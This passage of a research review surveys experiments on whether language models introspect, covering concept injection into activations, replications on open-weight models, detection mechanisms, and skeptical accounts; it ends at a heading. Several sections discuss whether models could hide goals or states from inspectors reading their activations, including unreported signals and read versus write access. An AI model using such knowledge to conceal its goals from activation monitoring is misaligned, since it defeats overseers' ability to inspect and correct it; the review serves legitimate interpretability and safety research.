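Since the concept directions come from a model's responses to text, an injection might just make the model hallucinate that the word is in its input. Lindsey tested this by showing a model a sentence, such as one about an old clock ticking on a wall, and injecting an unrelated concept, such as "bread", over its tokens. The model had to repeat the sentence in one version of the test, and in another it had to say immediately what word it thought about while reading.

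A judge matched the model's word to the closest word on a list of ten, so a model that ignored the injection would score about 10%. All the models got both tasks right for the same sentence and concept much more often than chance, and Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. The models could therefore produce either the sentence or the concept, depending on the request, so the injection didn't simply overwrite what they had read.

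This is weaker evidence of introspection than the main experiment, because a model inclined to say "bread" could name the word without recognizing anything about its own state. Lindsey doesn't find the result very surprising, since the middle layers of networks are known to carry information more abstract than the text. The result also depends on details of the prompt, since the Opus models did substantially worse without the instruction to answer immediately.

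### Disowning words and claiming them

Lindsey next tested whether the model introspects without being asked to. The experiment used prefilling, in which a developer writes part of a model's answer and the model then reads those words as its own earlier output. Lindsey again showed the model a sentence and asked what word came to mind, but prefilled the answer with an unrelated word such as "bread". When asked whether it had meant to say that, the model typically replied that it had been an accident.

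A model could tell that it hadn't meant to say "bread" by rereading the sentence and working out that the word would be an odd answer, or by consulting its activations from before the answer, which encode what it was about to say. To test which it used, Lindsey injected "bread" into the model's activations over the original sentence and left the text unchanged. A model relying on the text alone should still have disowned the word, but Opus 4.1 disowned it less often and sometimes invented a reason for having chosen it.

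Two controls support the second explanation. Injecting a different word over the sentence did not have the same effect, so disturbing the activations was not enough by itself. Injecting "bread" after the prefilled answer, during the follow-up question, also failed to produce it. The model seems to check whether the prefilled word matches what it was preparing to say at that point. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the effect most strongly, but many other models showed it to some degree.

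In Opus 4.1, the effect was strongest at a layer slightly over halfway through the network. The layer that had worked best in the other two experiments did not produce it. Lindsey concludes that introspection in these models is a collection of separate mechanisms, so a model's performance on one test may be weak evidence of its performance on another.

Shiller agrees that the model probably uses its earlier activations but questions whether that amounts to introspection. A model that predicts human writing has to detect errors in a text, because people often follow an error with an apology or an explanation, for instance that a cat walked across the keyboard. Recomputing what should have come next would be wasteful if the answer is already available. On this account, the injection changes a stored expectation about the text, and the model doesn't need to represent its own state as such.

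Whichever account is right, the model in this experiment used its earlier activations without being asked to examine itself. The check also went wrong when the model treated a planted expectation as its own intention, which shows that a model can have access to a state without knowing where it came from.

### From noticing a concept to hiding one

The 20% figure measures how often Opus 4.1 reports concepts that a researcher plants in its activations, and a model can have information that it doesn't report. So even someone who accepts the prerequisite claim can't safely conclude that Opus 4.1 would miss much of what it needed to hide. Shiller suggests that the lack of false positives may reflect a general resistance to admitting tampering, perhaps because a model is easier to manipulate if users can convince it that it has been tampered with. If so, that resistance would also suppress correct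 reports, and the models would have more access to their activations than their scores indicate.

An injected concept is also a poor stand-in for a goal. It comes from outside the model and has nothing to do with the conversation, which may be what makes it noticeable. A goal that the model was pursuing would come from its own processing and fit what it was doing. Injecting an unrelated concept such as "bread" can't show whether the model would find such a goal harder to detect, because nothing would clash with it, or easier to report, because the goal would already be guiding its choices.

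Lindsey also never asked the models where the concept was or along which direction they encoded it, so the experiments don't test knowledge of the encoding. Noticing a concept also doesn't remove it. When a model correctly copied out the sentence about the clock with "bread" injected over it, its output gave no sign of the concept, but an inspector reading the activations along the bread direction would have found it. Only one other experiment of Lindsey's tested whether models could change such a reading themselves, by having them think or not think about a word while writing something else.

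## What replications found about reliability and mechanism (December 2025 to spring 2026)

Lindsey's experiments did not explain why the best models reported only about a fifth of injected concepts, or what happens inside a network when it reports one. Outside researchers could not investigate this in Claude because Anthropic does not release its weights. From November 2025, they repeated the experiment on open-weight models, where they could read every layer, switch parts off and train the models further.

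### Noticing an injection without knowing what it is

In *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, two of the largest open models. They varied the injection layer and strength over nearly 88,000 trials and separately counted how often a model detected an injection and how often it named the concept.

| | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.1 405B |
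|---|---|---|
| Noticed an injection, at the best layer | 53.9% (layer 30) | 31.7% (layer 30) |
| Named the concept, at the best layer | 13.9% (layer 70) | 12.9% (layer 30) |
| Share of wrong names that were "apple" | 74.8% | 21.3% |

The first two rows are averages over several injection strengths and leave out incoherent answers, which strong injections often cause. Neither model claimed an injection on a control trial, but Qwen had only 30 control trials and Llama 50, so their false-positive rates could be as high as 9.5% and 5.8%, by the same calculation as for Lindsey's controls.

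About three-quarters of Qwen's wrong answers were "apple", and the next most common was "dog". A model with imprecise access to an injected concept should instead make near misses, such as "music" for "harmonies". "Apple" seems to be Qwen's default example of a word, since Qwen gives it a 97% probability in reply to "Name a word". Even excluding "apple", the wrong answers were more concrete and more pleasant than the injected concepts.

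Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the models can tell that something has happened but not what. On their account, a model names the right concept only because the injection keeps pushing it toward the word while it answers. When they stopped the injection at the end of the question, Qwen noticed it about as often as before but mentioned the concept much less often, at least for injections at layer 50 and later. The timing of the answers is also consistent with this account. With injections at layer 35, wrong names appeared after about 12 words and right ones after about 43, as if the injection needed that long to overcome the default answer.

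They also planted the concept word in the conversation as the model's earlier reply, so that it appeared to have said "Bread." instead of its usual "Ok." This helped Qwen more with naming the concept than with noticing the injection. At layer 35, naming rose from 6.1% to 23.8%, while the largest improvement in noticing at any layer was 11.4 percentage points. Noticing and naming therefore seem to rely at least partly on different processes.

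### Ruling out a bias toward yes

An injection might also make a model more likely to answer yes to any question. *Introspection or entropy?* describes this effect in open models, which were more likely to answer yes under injection even to questions such as "Is the Earth flat?"

Lederman and Mahowald found little bias toward yes on plain factual questions, but a good deal on strange questions worded like the one about injected thoughts. Under a strong injection at layer 30, Qwen said 29% of the time that it felt as though it had hands. It said yes 16.3% of the time when asked whether Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. At many layers, it reported an injection in another model as often as in itself. It clearly said yes more often about itself only at some layers, mostly between 20 and 35. Some of the detection in the table therefore comes from a bias toward yes that this kind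 of prompt brings out.

Other tasks avoid this problem because a bias toward yes can't help with them. In Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, a general shift toward yes explained all the apparent success at yes-or-no detection. But the model could still identify which of ten sentences had received an injection up to 88% of the time (chance is 10%), and which of two injections was stronger 83% of the time (chance is 50%). Both abilities disappeared when the injection was made after the early layers.

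In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested the objection geometrically in Google's Gemma 3 27B. They injected each of 500 concepts 100 times, then split the concepts into 242 that Gemma detected at least 32% of the time and 258 that it detected less often. They chose the 32% cutoff because it made the two groups easiest to tell apart by their concept directions. Detection rates ranged from 100% for "garlic" and 97% for "trees" to 0% for "silk", "irony" and 61 others. Gemma did best with vivid, concrete concepts, whereas Opus 4.1 had done best with abstract nouns.

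Suppose that an injection v makes Gemma say yes only to the extent that v points along a single "yes" direction d. Reversing the injection reverses its reading along d:

(−v)·d = −(v·d)

If Gemma's reports depended only on how far a vector pointed along a single direction, a vector v and its opposite, −v, could not both produce a yes. The researchers made v by subtracting one concept's vector from another's, for example trees from garlic, then reversed the subtraction to get −v. Both vectors produced reports for 23.3% of pairs of concepts that Gemma usually detected, compared with 3.2% of pairs that it usually didn't.

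A single direction still explains part of the result. This direction separates the average of the concepts Gemma usually detected from the average of those it usually missed. When the researchers replaced a usually detected concept's component along this direction with that of a usually missed concept, detection fell from 66.1% to 39.0%. When they kept that component and replaced everything else, detection fell to 44.4%, so both parts matter about equally.

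Macar and colleagues also rewrote the prompt so that it rewarded the model for detecting an injection but penalized it for mentioning any concept. Gemma and Qwen3-235B still detected injections at moderate rates, with no false positives. This is evidence against Shiller's suggestion that a model says yes to get a chance to talk about the concept. The lack of false positives depended on the trial number in the prompt, though. The researchers numbered their trials from 1 to 10, and when they tried "Trial 30", Gemma reliably claimed to detect apples.

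### A signal that the answer leaves out

Some models carry information about an injection even when they answer that there was none. *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek et al., 2026) found this in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B. A transformer stores intermediate results for earlier tokens in a cache and uses them when processing later tokens. The researchers injected a concept while the model read the first exchange of a conversation, then removed the injection before asking about it. By then nothing was directly altering the model's activations, and the text contained no odd words that would reveal the injection, so the model had to rely on traces in the cache.

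One replication measured the probability of "yes" as the next token, which reveals effects too small to show up in a few hundred sampled answers. At first, this probability was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. The researchers then added the abstract of Lindsey's paper and a document explaining how a transformer's earlier activations remain available to it. The probability of "yes" rose to 39.9% with an injection and 0.8% without one.

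The document's content mattered more than its length. In Vogel's *Small Models Can Introspect, Too* (2025), the blog post this work grew out of, the probability of "yes" after an injection of "cat" was 53.1% with the informative document and 4.2% with filler text of the same length. It was 22.3% with a prompt that gave the wrong location for the injection.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues traced the signal with the logit lens, which applies the model's final matrix to the residual stream at earlier layers to show which token the model would favor if it stopped there. The signal for "yes" appeared around layer 48 of 64, came close to 100% around layer 60, and dropped sharply in the last two or three layers. Lederman and Mahowald saw something similar in their two larger models. In trials where the model denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000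 times higher than in trials without an injection.

Injections also shifted answers to confusing questions, such as whether snakes have eyelids, by up to 25.8 percentage points. Under several prompts, this shift was larger than the shift in answers about the injection itself, so some of the effect may come from greater uncertainty. Prompts also don't carry over between models. The document that helped Qwen lowered Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9% on a measure where guessing gives 50%.

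The researchers also tested whether the trace in the cache shows which concept they had injected. They injected one of nine, gave the model a numbered list of all nine in shuffled order, and used the logit lens to read which number it favored. Because the answer was a number whose meaning changed with each shuffle, a mere tendency to say "cat" would not help. They scored the result by mutual information:

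I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Here X is the injected concept and Y is the concept the readout picks. H(X) is the uncertainty about X beforehand, in bits, and H(X | Y) is the uncertainty left once Y is known. With nine equally likely concepts, H(X) = log₂(9) ≈ 3.17 bits, so a perfect readout would score 3.17 and a useless one 0.

With the informative document, the readout scored 1.05 bits, equivalent to narrowing nine equally likely concepts down to about four (3.17 − 1.05 = 2.12 bits of uncertainty remain, and 2^2.12 ≈ 4.3). Without the document, it scored 0.61 bits, equivalent to narrowing them down to about six.

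Of 24 prompts, the one that best revealed which concept was present scored 1.66 bits. With that prompt, the readout recognized "programming" 99.9% of the time but never recognized "cats" or "bread". The model's yes-or-no answers about whether any concept was present were no better than guessing under the same prompt.

This seems to conflict with Lederman and Mahowald's claim that models don't know what was injected. They reply that a readout shows only that the injection left a lasting trace, which the model may not have recognized. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit. The distinction matters for the prerequisite claim because an inspector with the right tool can use a trace whether or not the model recognizes it.

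### How Gemma detects an injection

Macar and colleagues looked for the parts of Gemma that produce the "yes". Each layer of a transformer has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token's numbers separately. The researchers replaced the output of one part at a time with what it would have been without an injection. Replacing an attention part's output made little difference. Replacing the output of the MLP at layer 45 of 62 cut detection from 39.0% to 24.2%, the largest drop from any single part.

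They then used transcoders, tools that break an MLP's work into thousands of features, each of which responds to a particular kind of content. The features with the most influence on the answer promoted "no". These gate features are active by default, and an injection in either direction suppresses them. The suppression comes from hundreds of thousands of features in earlier layers, which the researchers call evidence carriers. Each carrier responds to disturbances in a particular direction. For example, some respond to geological terms and become active when "granite" is injected.

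In simplified form, a gate's activity is

gate = max(0, b − Σᵢ eᵢ), where eᵢ = max(0, v·dᵢ)

Here b is the gate's default activity, v is the injection and dᵢ is the direction that carrier i responds to most strongly. Suppose b = 10 and four carriers have the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). Injecting bread at strength 1 adds (3, 4). The evidence is then 3 + 4 = 7, which leaves the gate at 10 − 7 = 3, and the model still outputs "no". At strength 2, the injection is (6, 8), the evidence is 14 and the gate closes completely. The reversed injection (−6, −8) also closes it, through the other two carriers, so opposite injections can both lead to a "yes".

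To test this account, the researchers reset the top 200 gate features to their normal levels during an injection, and detection fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the quieted levels into trials without an injection, Gemma claimed to detect one up to 25.1% of the time. Switching off the carriers roughly doubled the activity of the most important gate. No small group of carriers was essential, as expected if each contributes only a little evidence.

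Naming an injected concept depends on largely different mechanisms from detecting one. To test naming separately, the researchers started Gemma's answer with the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought" and let it continue. With the gates reset, Gemma still named the concept correctly 46.2% of the time, down from 57.7%. Naming also improved as the injection moved to later layers, whereas detection was best for injections in the middle layers.

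### Where the ability comes from

Before its final stages of training, Gemma claimed to detect an injection about 40% of the time, whether or not there was one. The main gate's inverted response was also much weaker. Macar and colleagues looked for the training stage responsible for these changes using OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model whose developers publish versions from every stage.

OLMo's reports became accurate through direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses to favor the better one. Supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to imitate good responses, had not made them accurate. The researchers then took the version that had only had supervised fine-tuning and trained it themselves on 5,000 response pairs.

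| Additional training | Detection rate minus false-positive rate |
|---|---|
| None | −11.5 points |
| Favor the better response over the worse one (DPO) | +14.4 |
| Imitate the better response | −13.5 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" swapped | −21.8 |

The effect seems to come from the contrast between good and bad responses and to depend little on their subject. Training only on pairs about mathematics gave a gain of 7.8 points, and training only on multilingual pairs gave 14.9, although neither subject has any obvious connection to injected thoughts. The researchers don't know why preference training has this effect.

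### Unable to tell or unwilling to say

Chat models also learn to refuse certain requests and, often, to deny having thoughts. Macar and colleagues suspected that this suppresses accurate reports. When they removed from Gemma's activations the direction most associated with refusing harmful requests, detection rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false positives rose from 0% to 7.3%. Four other models also improved, OLMo the least, and removing a random direction did not help. Detection also rose when the researchers trained models to prefer answers that affirm having internal states, while false positives stayed near zero. Training them to sound more emotional mostly produced false positives.

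Gemma might have become better at detecting injections or just readier to say yes. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to analyze perception, separates the two. It pictures an observer who says yes whenever the evidence passes a threshold. A lower threshold raises both detection and false positives, but it does not change the observer's sensitivity, d′:

d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-positive rate)

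The function z turns a rate into a position on the bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. For Gemma without the refusal direction, d′ = 0.35 − (−1.45) ≈ 1.8. For the original Gemma, a false-positive rate of zero would make d′ infinite. But if the true rate was 0.1%, low enough that a few hundred trials could produce no false positives, d′ = −1.24 − (−3.09) ≈ 1.85. On that assumption, Gemma's sensitivity hardly changed, and removing the refusal direction only lowered its threshold for reporting what it could already detect.

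Disturbances that carry no meaning give more direct evidence of the same split. *Language models recognize dropout and Gaussian noise applied to their activations* (Fornasiere, Bronzi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open models with 8 to 36 billion parameters. Dropout sets randomly chosen activations to zero and scales up the rest, so that (3, 4) might become (0, 8). Gaussian noise adds a small random amount to every activation. Neither pushes a model toward a word, such as "bread", that could give the disturbance away.

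All eight models were at least about 80% accurate at identifying which of two sentences the researchers had disturbed, and most reached 100%. At the same disturbance strengths, they still answered simple questions about the sentences correctly at least 95% of the time, so they weren't just picking the disturbed sentence whatever the question. The models also did not generally assign lower probability to the disturbed sentences, so lower probability doesn't explain their accuracy either.

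OLMo-3.1-32B was among the models that could locate a disturbance accurately, but it rarely said yes when the researchers showed it a single sentence and asked whether they had disturbed it. After supervised fine-tuning, it had said yes more often when the disturbance was stronger. DPO then made it say yes less often without reducing its sensitivity. It also became less likely to say yes to questions with no right answer, such as whether a coin the researchers had flipped had landed on heads. OLMo seems to have learned to say no when in doubt, rather than specifically to deny things about itself. That may be why removing the refusal direction helped it so little.

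OLMo could locate a disturbed sentence before any of this later training, but Macar and colleagues found that it could not accurately report injected concepts until after preference training with DPO. Pretraining may make the model sensitive to disturbances, and preference training may then connect that sensitivity to its answers. This is only one way to reconcile the two studies, which used different disturbances and different questions.

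Naming the disturbance was much harder here too. Only two models, both Qwen models, got better at telling dropout from noise as the disturbance grew stronger. Accuracy also depended heavily on the words offered as options. At the highest strength, Qwen3-32B correctly identified noise 14.5% of the time when the options were "dropout" and "noise", but 86.7% of the time when they were "masking" and "jitter". Its strong prior preference for the word "dropout" had hidden most of its ability to tell the two apart.

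Even a willing, well-prompted model may fail to report its preferences if the layers that drive its choices come too late to inform the report. Atkinson and colleagues trained models to choose according to hidden preferences, then compared the layers that mattered most for choosing and for reporting. In models that reported their preferences accurately, layer 38 mattered most for both. In models that reported them badly, layer 38 still mattered most for reporting, but layer 49, which is probably too late to inform the report, mattered most for choosing.

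### How far training can raise detection

Macar and colleagues also trained a single vector that they added to Gemma's activations on every trial. They trained it on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. Detection rose by 74.7 percentage points, and the share of trials in which Gemma both detected the injection and named the concept rose by 54.7 points, still with no false positives. A lower threshold for reporting an injection can't easily explain this alone. By the formula for d′, lowering the threshold enough to add 75 points of detection would raise a false-positive rate of 0.1% to at least 20%. But the vector is the same on every trial, so it can't carry information about whether there is an injection, and it must work by improving the use of processes that Gemma already had.

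Rivera and Africa (2025), in *Steering Awareness*, went further and fine-tuned seven models to detect injections, using 500 concepts for training and 121 others for testing. These are some of their results:

| Model | Detection before | Detection after | Concept named after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 7.9% | 95.5% | 71.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.6% | 85.5% | 71.4% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 38.9% |
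| Llama 3 8B | 8.1% | 43.3% | 29.1% |

None of the trained models gave a false positive in the main test. A model with 7 billion parameters can therefore learn to detect far more injections than Claude Opus 4.1 reported without such training. The two models of that size got different results, so parameter count alone doesn't determine how well the training works.

The skill was narrow, though. The trained Gemma 2 9B detected vectors made by other methods only if they pointed in roughly the same direction as those used in training. It ignored random noise 94% of the time, possibly because some of its training examples contained noise. Training also cut Gemma's score on a set of grade-school math problems from 82.8% to 13.0%. Weakening the trained changes by a tenth raised the score to 33.2% without reducing detection.

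Prompting is better evidence than fine-tuning that the ability was there all along, because a prompt changes no weights. The rise in Qwen's detection rate from 0.3% to 39.9% with a prompt is therefore the clearest sign that a model can have much more access to its activations than a standard test shows. Fine-tuning on hundreds of examples, by contrast, might teach a model something new. Rivera and Africa found that the original Gemma already transformed injected vectors in a similarly predictable way, which suggests that training redirected an existing process, but their evidence for this is limited. Before using a low detection rate as a limit on what a model could hide, researchers would have to show that a better prompt or a little training would not raise the rate.

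Detecting an injection did not help models resist it. Rivera and Africa injected vectors that pushed models toward wrong answers to factual questions, and all five trained models they tested gave those answers more often than the originals did. For Gemma, the rate rose from 14.1% to 39.6%. This is partly because the original models tended to produce gibberish under strong injections, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. But the trained models evidently could not use what they detected to cancel the injection's effect. In Kowalski and colleagues' terms, they had gained read access without the necessary write access.

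## Whether noticing an anomaly counts as introspection (May to December 2026)

The replications showed that models can often notice an injected thought, but not what kind of process leads them to answer "yes" when asked about it. During 2026, several skeptics argued that this process may be as simple as a smoke alarm's, which responds reliably to smoke without representing anything about itself. The dispute that followed is partly about experiments and partly about what "introspection" should mean.

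### An alarm without self-knowledge

Singh and colleagues accept that concept injection meets the first of their two conditions, privileged access, because nothing in the text reveals the injection. They doubt that it meets the second, second-order representation, because the simple rule that reports tampering whenever an activation grows too long could also pass the test. In the two-number example, suppose that activations normally have a length of about 5 and that the rule reports tampering above 7:

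| Activation | Length | Report |
|---|---|---|
| Normal: (5, 0) | 5 | No |
| Bread injected at strength 2: (11, 8) | √(121 + 64) ≈ 13.6 | Yes |
| The same injection reversed: (−1, −8) | √(1 + 64) ≈ 8.1 | Yes |

This rule makes no mistakes here, and it responds to the activations, not the text. It even outputs "yes" for opposite injections, as Gemma often did. But it only compares a length with a threshold and outputs a stock sentence.

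Claude Opus 4.1 probably doesn't use exactly this rule, because random directions had to be much larger than concept directions before the model noticed them, and a rule based on length would respond to both at about the same size. But a more complicated rule could also be first-order, meaning that it reacts to a state without representing anything about it. Singh and colleagues borrow a comparison from the philosopher William Ramsey. A bimetallic strip bends as it warms, so its shape tracks the temperature, but calling the shape a representation of temperature adds no explanation unless some system uses it as a stand-in for temperature.

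They suggest three kinds of better evidence. A state that represents abnormal processing should respond to many kinds of abnormality. The model should use it for more than the report, for example to hedge or to correct itself. And researchers should be able to separate what the state represents from the cue that triggers it. For the length rule, that would mean testing unaltered long activations and altered activations of normal length.

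Existing results are mixed on the first two points. Eight open models were sensitive to both dropout and random noise, but the models that Rivera and Africa trained to detect injections did not use what they detected to correct themselves.

### A third kind of trial

Lindsey's main experiment had only two kinds of trial, with and without an injection. "Someone altered my activations" and "something about my state is unusual" were therefore true on exactly the same trials, so we can't tell from a model's score which of them it was responding to. Singh and colleagues added a third kind of trial. They left the activations alone and put about 20 sentences before the usual question, telling the model, for example, that it was obsessed with olives and that olives were the key to happiness. They used 32 concepts and five open models.

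When the models could answer only yes or no to whether a thought had been injected, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern of few false positives and a fair number of detections. But they also reported injections on many trials with the manipulative prompt, as did Gemma 3 27B. Gemma reported 10.9% of real injections and none on ordinary control trials, but it reported a nonexistent injection on 48.5% of the trials with the manipulative prompt.

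The researchers then told the models about all three kinds of trial and asked which one they were in. Llama did about as well as guessing, with a preference for "injection". Qwen mostly said that nothing had happened, and Gemma failed as well. In a version where the conversation already contained the model's agreement to take part, Llama answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | Llama said "nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt" |
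|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Added the manipulative prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Singh and colleagues count this as a failure because Llama attributed real injections to the prompt almost as often as it identified them correctly. That seems slightly harsh. Llama answered "injection" more than twice as often after a real injection as after the manipulative prompt, mostly because it reported an anomaly more often after injections. When it did report one, it answered "injection" 52% of the time after an injection and 38% of the time after the prompt. Its answers therefore seem to contain a little information about the source, though the researchers reported the layer and strength that gave the best results, which may overstate how much.

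The bottom row also raises a doubt about the test. The manipulation was visible in the text, so a model could identify it by reading, without access to its activations. Llama still answered more than half the time that nothing had happened. A model that misses 20 sentences about olives may have misunderstood the task, so its wrong answers may be weak evidence about introspection. In the version with two options, a model told to think constantly about olives could reasonably answer that someone had put a thought in its mind.

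The injections also worked best at a different depth than in Lindsey's experiment. Llama did best when the researchers injected at layer 2 of 80, where the residual stream still encodes little more than the current token. An injection there may have much the same effect as a change to the text. Opus 4.1, which Lindsey tested, did best with injections about two-thirds of the way through the network, so it might be better at telling an injection from a change to the text.

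Singh and colleagues conclude that success with two kinds of trial is not enough to show that these models introspect. They don't claim that the models lack introspection, and they expect that training could teach models to tell all three kinds apart. Even that would not establish second-order representation, since a model could learn to recognize some telltale mark of an injection. Failure would not rule it out either, since someone can know which tune is in their head without being able to say whether they heard it this morning or just thought of it. Singh and colleagues also reexamine experiments in which models predict labels computed from their own activations, and find that the input alone is enough to predict the labels.

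### Uncertainty mistaken for detection

*Introspection or entropy?* offers a more deflationary explanation, on which the model may not be detecting even an anomaly. An injection might simply make it less sure of every answer, including its usual "no". Let d be the score that the model gives "yes" minus the score that it gives "no". If these are the only two options, then

probability of "yes" = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

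Suppose that an injection halves d for every question. With made-up starting values, this would happen:

| Question | d without → with injection | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Did you detect an injected thought? | −4 → −2 | 1.8% → 11.9% |
| Is the Earth flat? | −8 → −4 | 0.03% → 1.8% |
| Is the Earth round? | 8 → 4 | 99.97% → 98.2% |

The model would now report an injection about one time in eight, although nothing in it has detected one. Its answers about the Earth would hardly change, even though d moved further for those questions. Lindsey's control with unrelated questions measured how often models said yes, so it could have missed an effect like this.

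The post measured d directly in 14 open models from five families, using 50 concepts, seven layers and five strengths. On average, injections moved d toward "yes" about as much for unrelated factual questions as for the question about injected thoughts. The difference was 0.013, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.138 to 0.163. But the averages for individual models ranged from −2.83 for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to +4.14 for one with 1.7 billion. The interval is far too narrow to reflect that spread, so it is a poor guide to what another model would do. The comparison could also hide a real detection signal. If the models start out more confident about the shape of the Earth than about injections, a general loss of confidence will move the factual questions more, which could cancel out the signal.

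Reversing the questions is a better test, because a loss of confidence should make models less certain about true statements as well as false ones. In the post, the reversed questions were whether the Earth is round and whether the trial was a control trial. In several models, injections moved obvious "yes" answers toward "no", and across all the questions, the starting value of d largely predicted the direction of the change. Some models didn't fit this pattern. In Gemma 1B, answers to both kinds of question moved toward "yes", and an injection made Qwen 14B more likely to answer that there hadn't been one.

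The post also asked models whether they had detected a thought about a specific concept, such as oceans when the injected word was "masquerades". None of the 14 models leaned toward "yes" significantly more when the question named the right concept than when it named a wrong one. When models do name the injected word correctly, the post, like Lederman and Mahowald, attributes this to the injection still pushing them toward that word.

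In a comment below the post, a researcher on the Qwen2.5-Coder-32B experiment replied that their results can't come from such a push. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues had switched the injection off before the model answered, which also reduces the general disturbance, and the readout could still partly recover the concept. Uncertainty is also a poor explanation for results on tests where the model has to locate the injection. A model that had only become less sure should spread its guesses over all ten sentences, yet a small Llama model could often pick the right one. Shrinking d by any factor also can't make "yes" more likely than "no", which leaves results such as Gemma's detection of "garlic" on every trial unexplained.

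Uncertainty therefore probably explains part of the yes-or-no results, and more in some models than in others. It does not explain the ability to locate an injection. A model using the length rule could easily locate one by comparing the lengths of activations in different sentences, so the objection about second-order representation still applies where the entropy objection fails.

### Trained denials and a messy year of results

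On December 4, 2026, Shiller's *LLM Introspection* reviewed a year of research on concept injection. Shiller reran the existing experiments on a wide range of models and tested how much of the results could be explained without introspection. Shiller concluded that the evidence is "fairly messy" and that other factors can produce much of the appearance of introspection.

Among other factors, Shiller examines chat models' denials that they have mental states. *As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) shows that such denials can depend on the chat template, the formatting that marks which parts of a conversation come from the user and which from the model. In eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters, the template made disclaimers such as "I'm just an AI" more common and phrases such as "I feel" less common. Maczan also found a direction in three models' activations that controlled the disclaimers.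 Adding it brought them back even without the template, while adding a random direction of the same size had little effect.

Denials make both kinds of score harder to interpret. They can hide real detections, as seems to have happened in Gemma. They can also make a model appear to distinguish trials with an injection from trials without one. A model trained to deny anything unusual about itself will produce almost no false positives. If an injection weakens that habit along with everything else, the model will sometimes say yes, but only on trials with an injection. This pattern would resemble Lindsey's result without any introspection. This is probably not the full explanation, because training models to affirm that they have internal states also improved detection without adding many false positives.

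The weight such alternatives deserve depends on how likely introspection was to begin with, and Shiller thinks we shouldn't assume that current training produces it. The earlier essay *Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* gives the reasons. Models first learn to predict text that other people or systems wrote, and a good model of the writer helps with this more than a good model of oneself. Later training rewards answers that users like or that a checker can verify, and it isn't obvious how introspection would help with either. An ability to notice odd combinations of concepts could well be useful, but noticing something odd is several steps away from representing it as a fact about oneself. Even if training produced one such skill, others need not follow, just as an animal that evolved to tell day from night would not see colors as a result.

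These reasons justify caution but are not conclusive. Preference training made OLMo's reports of injections accurate, although nobody had designed it to. So if developers did not aim for an ability, that is weak evidence that a model lacks it.

The models most likely to introspect are also the hardest for outsiders to study. Shiller concludes that it is up to researchers inside the companies to show that their models are different, since open models can produce similar results for reasons other than introspection.

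Lindsey coauthored *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, which already provides some evidence of that kind from an open model, Gemma. Singh and colleagues, who thank Lindsey for feedback, cite the paper as a first step toward finding a separate second-order process. So far, though, the gates and evidence carriers in Gemma look more like an elaborate alarm for anomalies than such a process.

### Functional and strong accounts

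Much of the disagreement is about definitions. Lindsey claims only that models have some "functional introspective awareness". A functional account defines introspection by what a system can do with information about its own states, and leaves open how closely the process resembles human self-awareness. The main accounts would classify the length rule differently:

| Account | Main requirement | Does the length rule count? |
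|---|---|---|
| Comșa and Shanahan | The state helps cause an accurate report | Yes |
| Song and colleagues | The process is more reliable than any equally cheap one open to an outsider | Yes, unless the outsider can read activations |
| Lindsey | The model also registers the state before or while reporting it | Not without further evidence |
| Singh and colleagues | A second-order representation produces the report | No |

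Lindsey's account is functional but stricter than that label suggests, because it also requires an internal representation of the state. Singh and colleagues dispute whether experiments have shown that models meet this requirement. They acknowledge that Lindsey did not claim introspection in their strong sense, and say they are criticizing the stronger reading that a phrase like "introspective awareness" invites.

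*Introspection in LLMs a proposal for how to think about it* adds that the model must form the higher-order state on the spot, and that this state must be closely connected to the one it describes. By this standard, a model that had memorized that it prefers quiet washing machines would not be introspecting when it reported the preference, even if the report were accurate.

There is a good case for the functional view. Singh and colleagues admit that they have no direct test for second-order representation, partly because philosophers disagree about what makes one state represent another. People might not always pass such a test either. Quanta Magazine's *New Research Tests Whether AI Models Know Their Own Thoughts* (2026) reports that some scholars think human introspection is an elaborate illusion. Singh and colleagues describe one view in which people work out their own mental states by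 the same kind of inference they use on others. They describe another in which someone asked whether they believe it will rain just considers whether it will rain, without inspecting the belief.

Psychology also offers evidence that people can mistake inference for introspection. *LLM introspection research is missing Nisbett and Wilson's* cites a 1977 study by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, in which outside observers could closely guess the explanations people gave for their own behavior. The post argues that research on language models has dropped this comparison with outsiders. This is true of concept injection, but not of the work by Binder, Song and their colleagues.

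Functional studies have also produced positive results. *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) defines introspection as hidden reasoning about the model's own policy, meaning its tendency to respond in certain ways, and builds a set of tests for it. It finds that leading models have privileged access to their own policies without special training, although success does not carry over easily between tasks or models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. A functional account can accommodate these mixed results by treating introspection as a set of abilities, since a model may have only some of them.

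### What an alarm contributes to hiding

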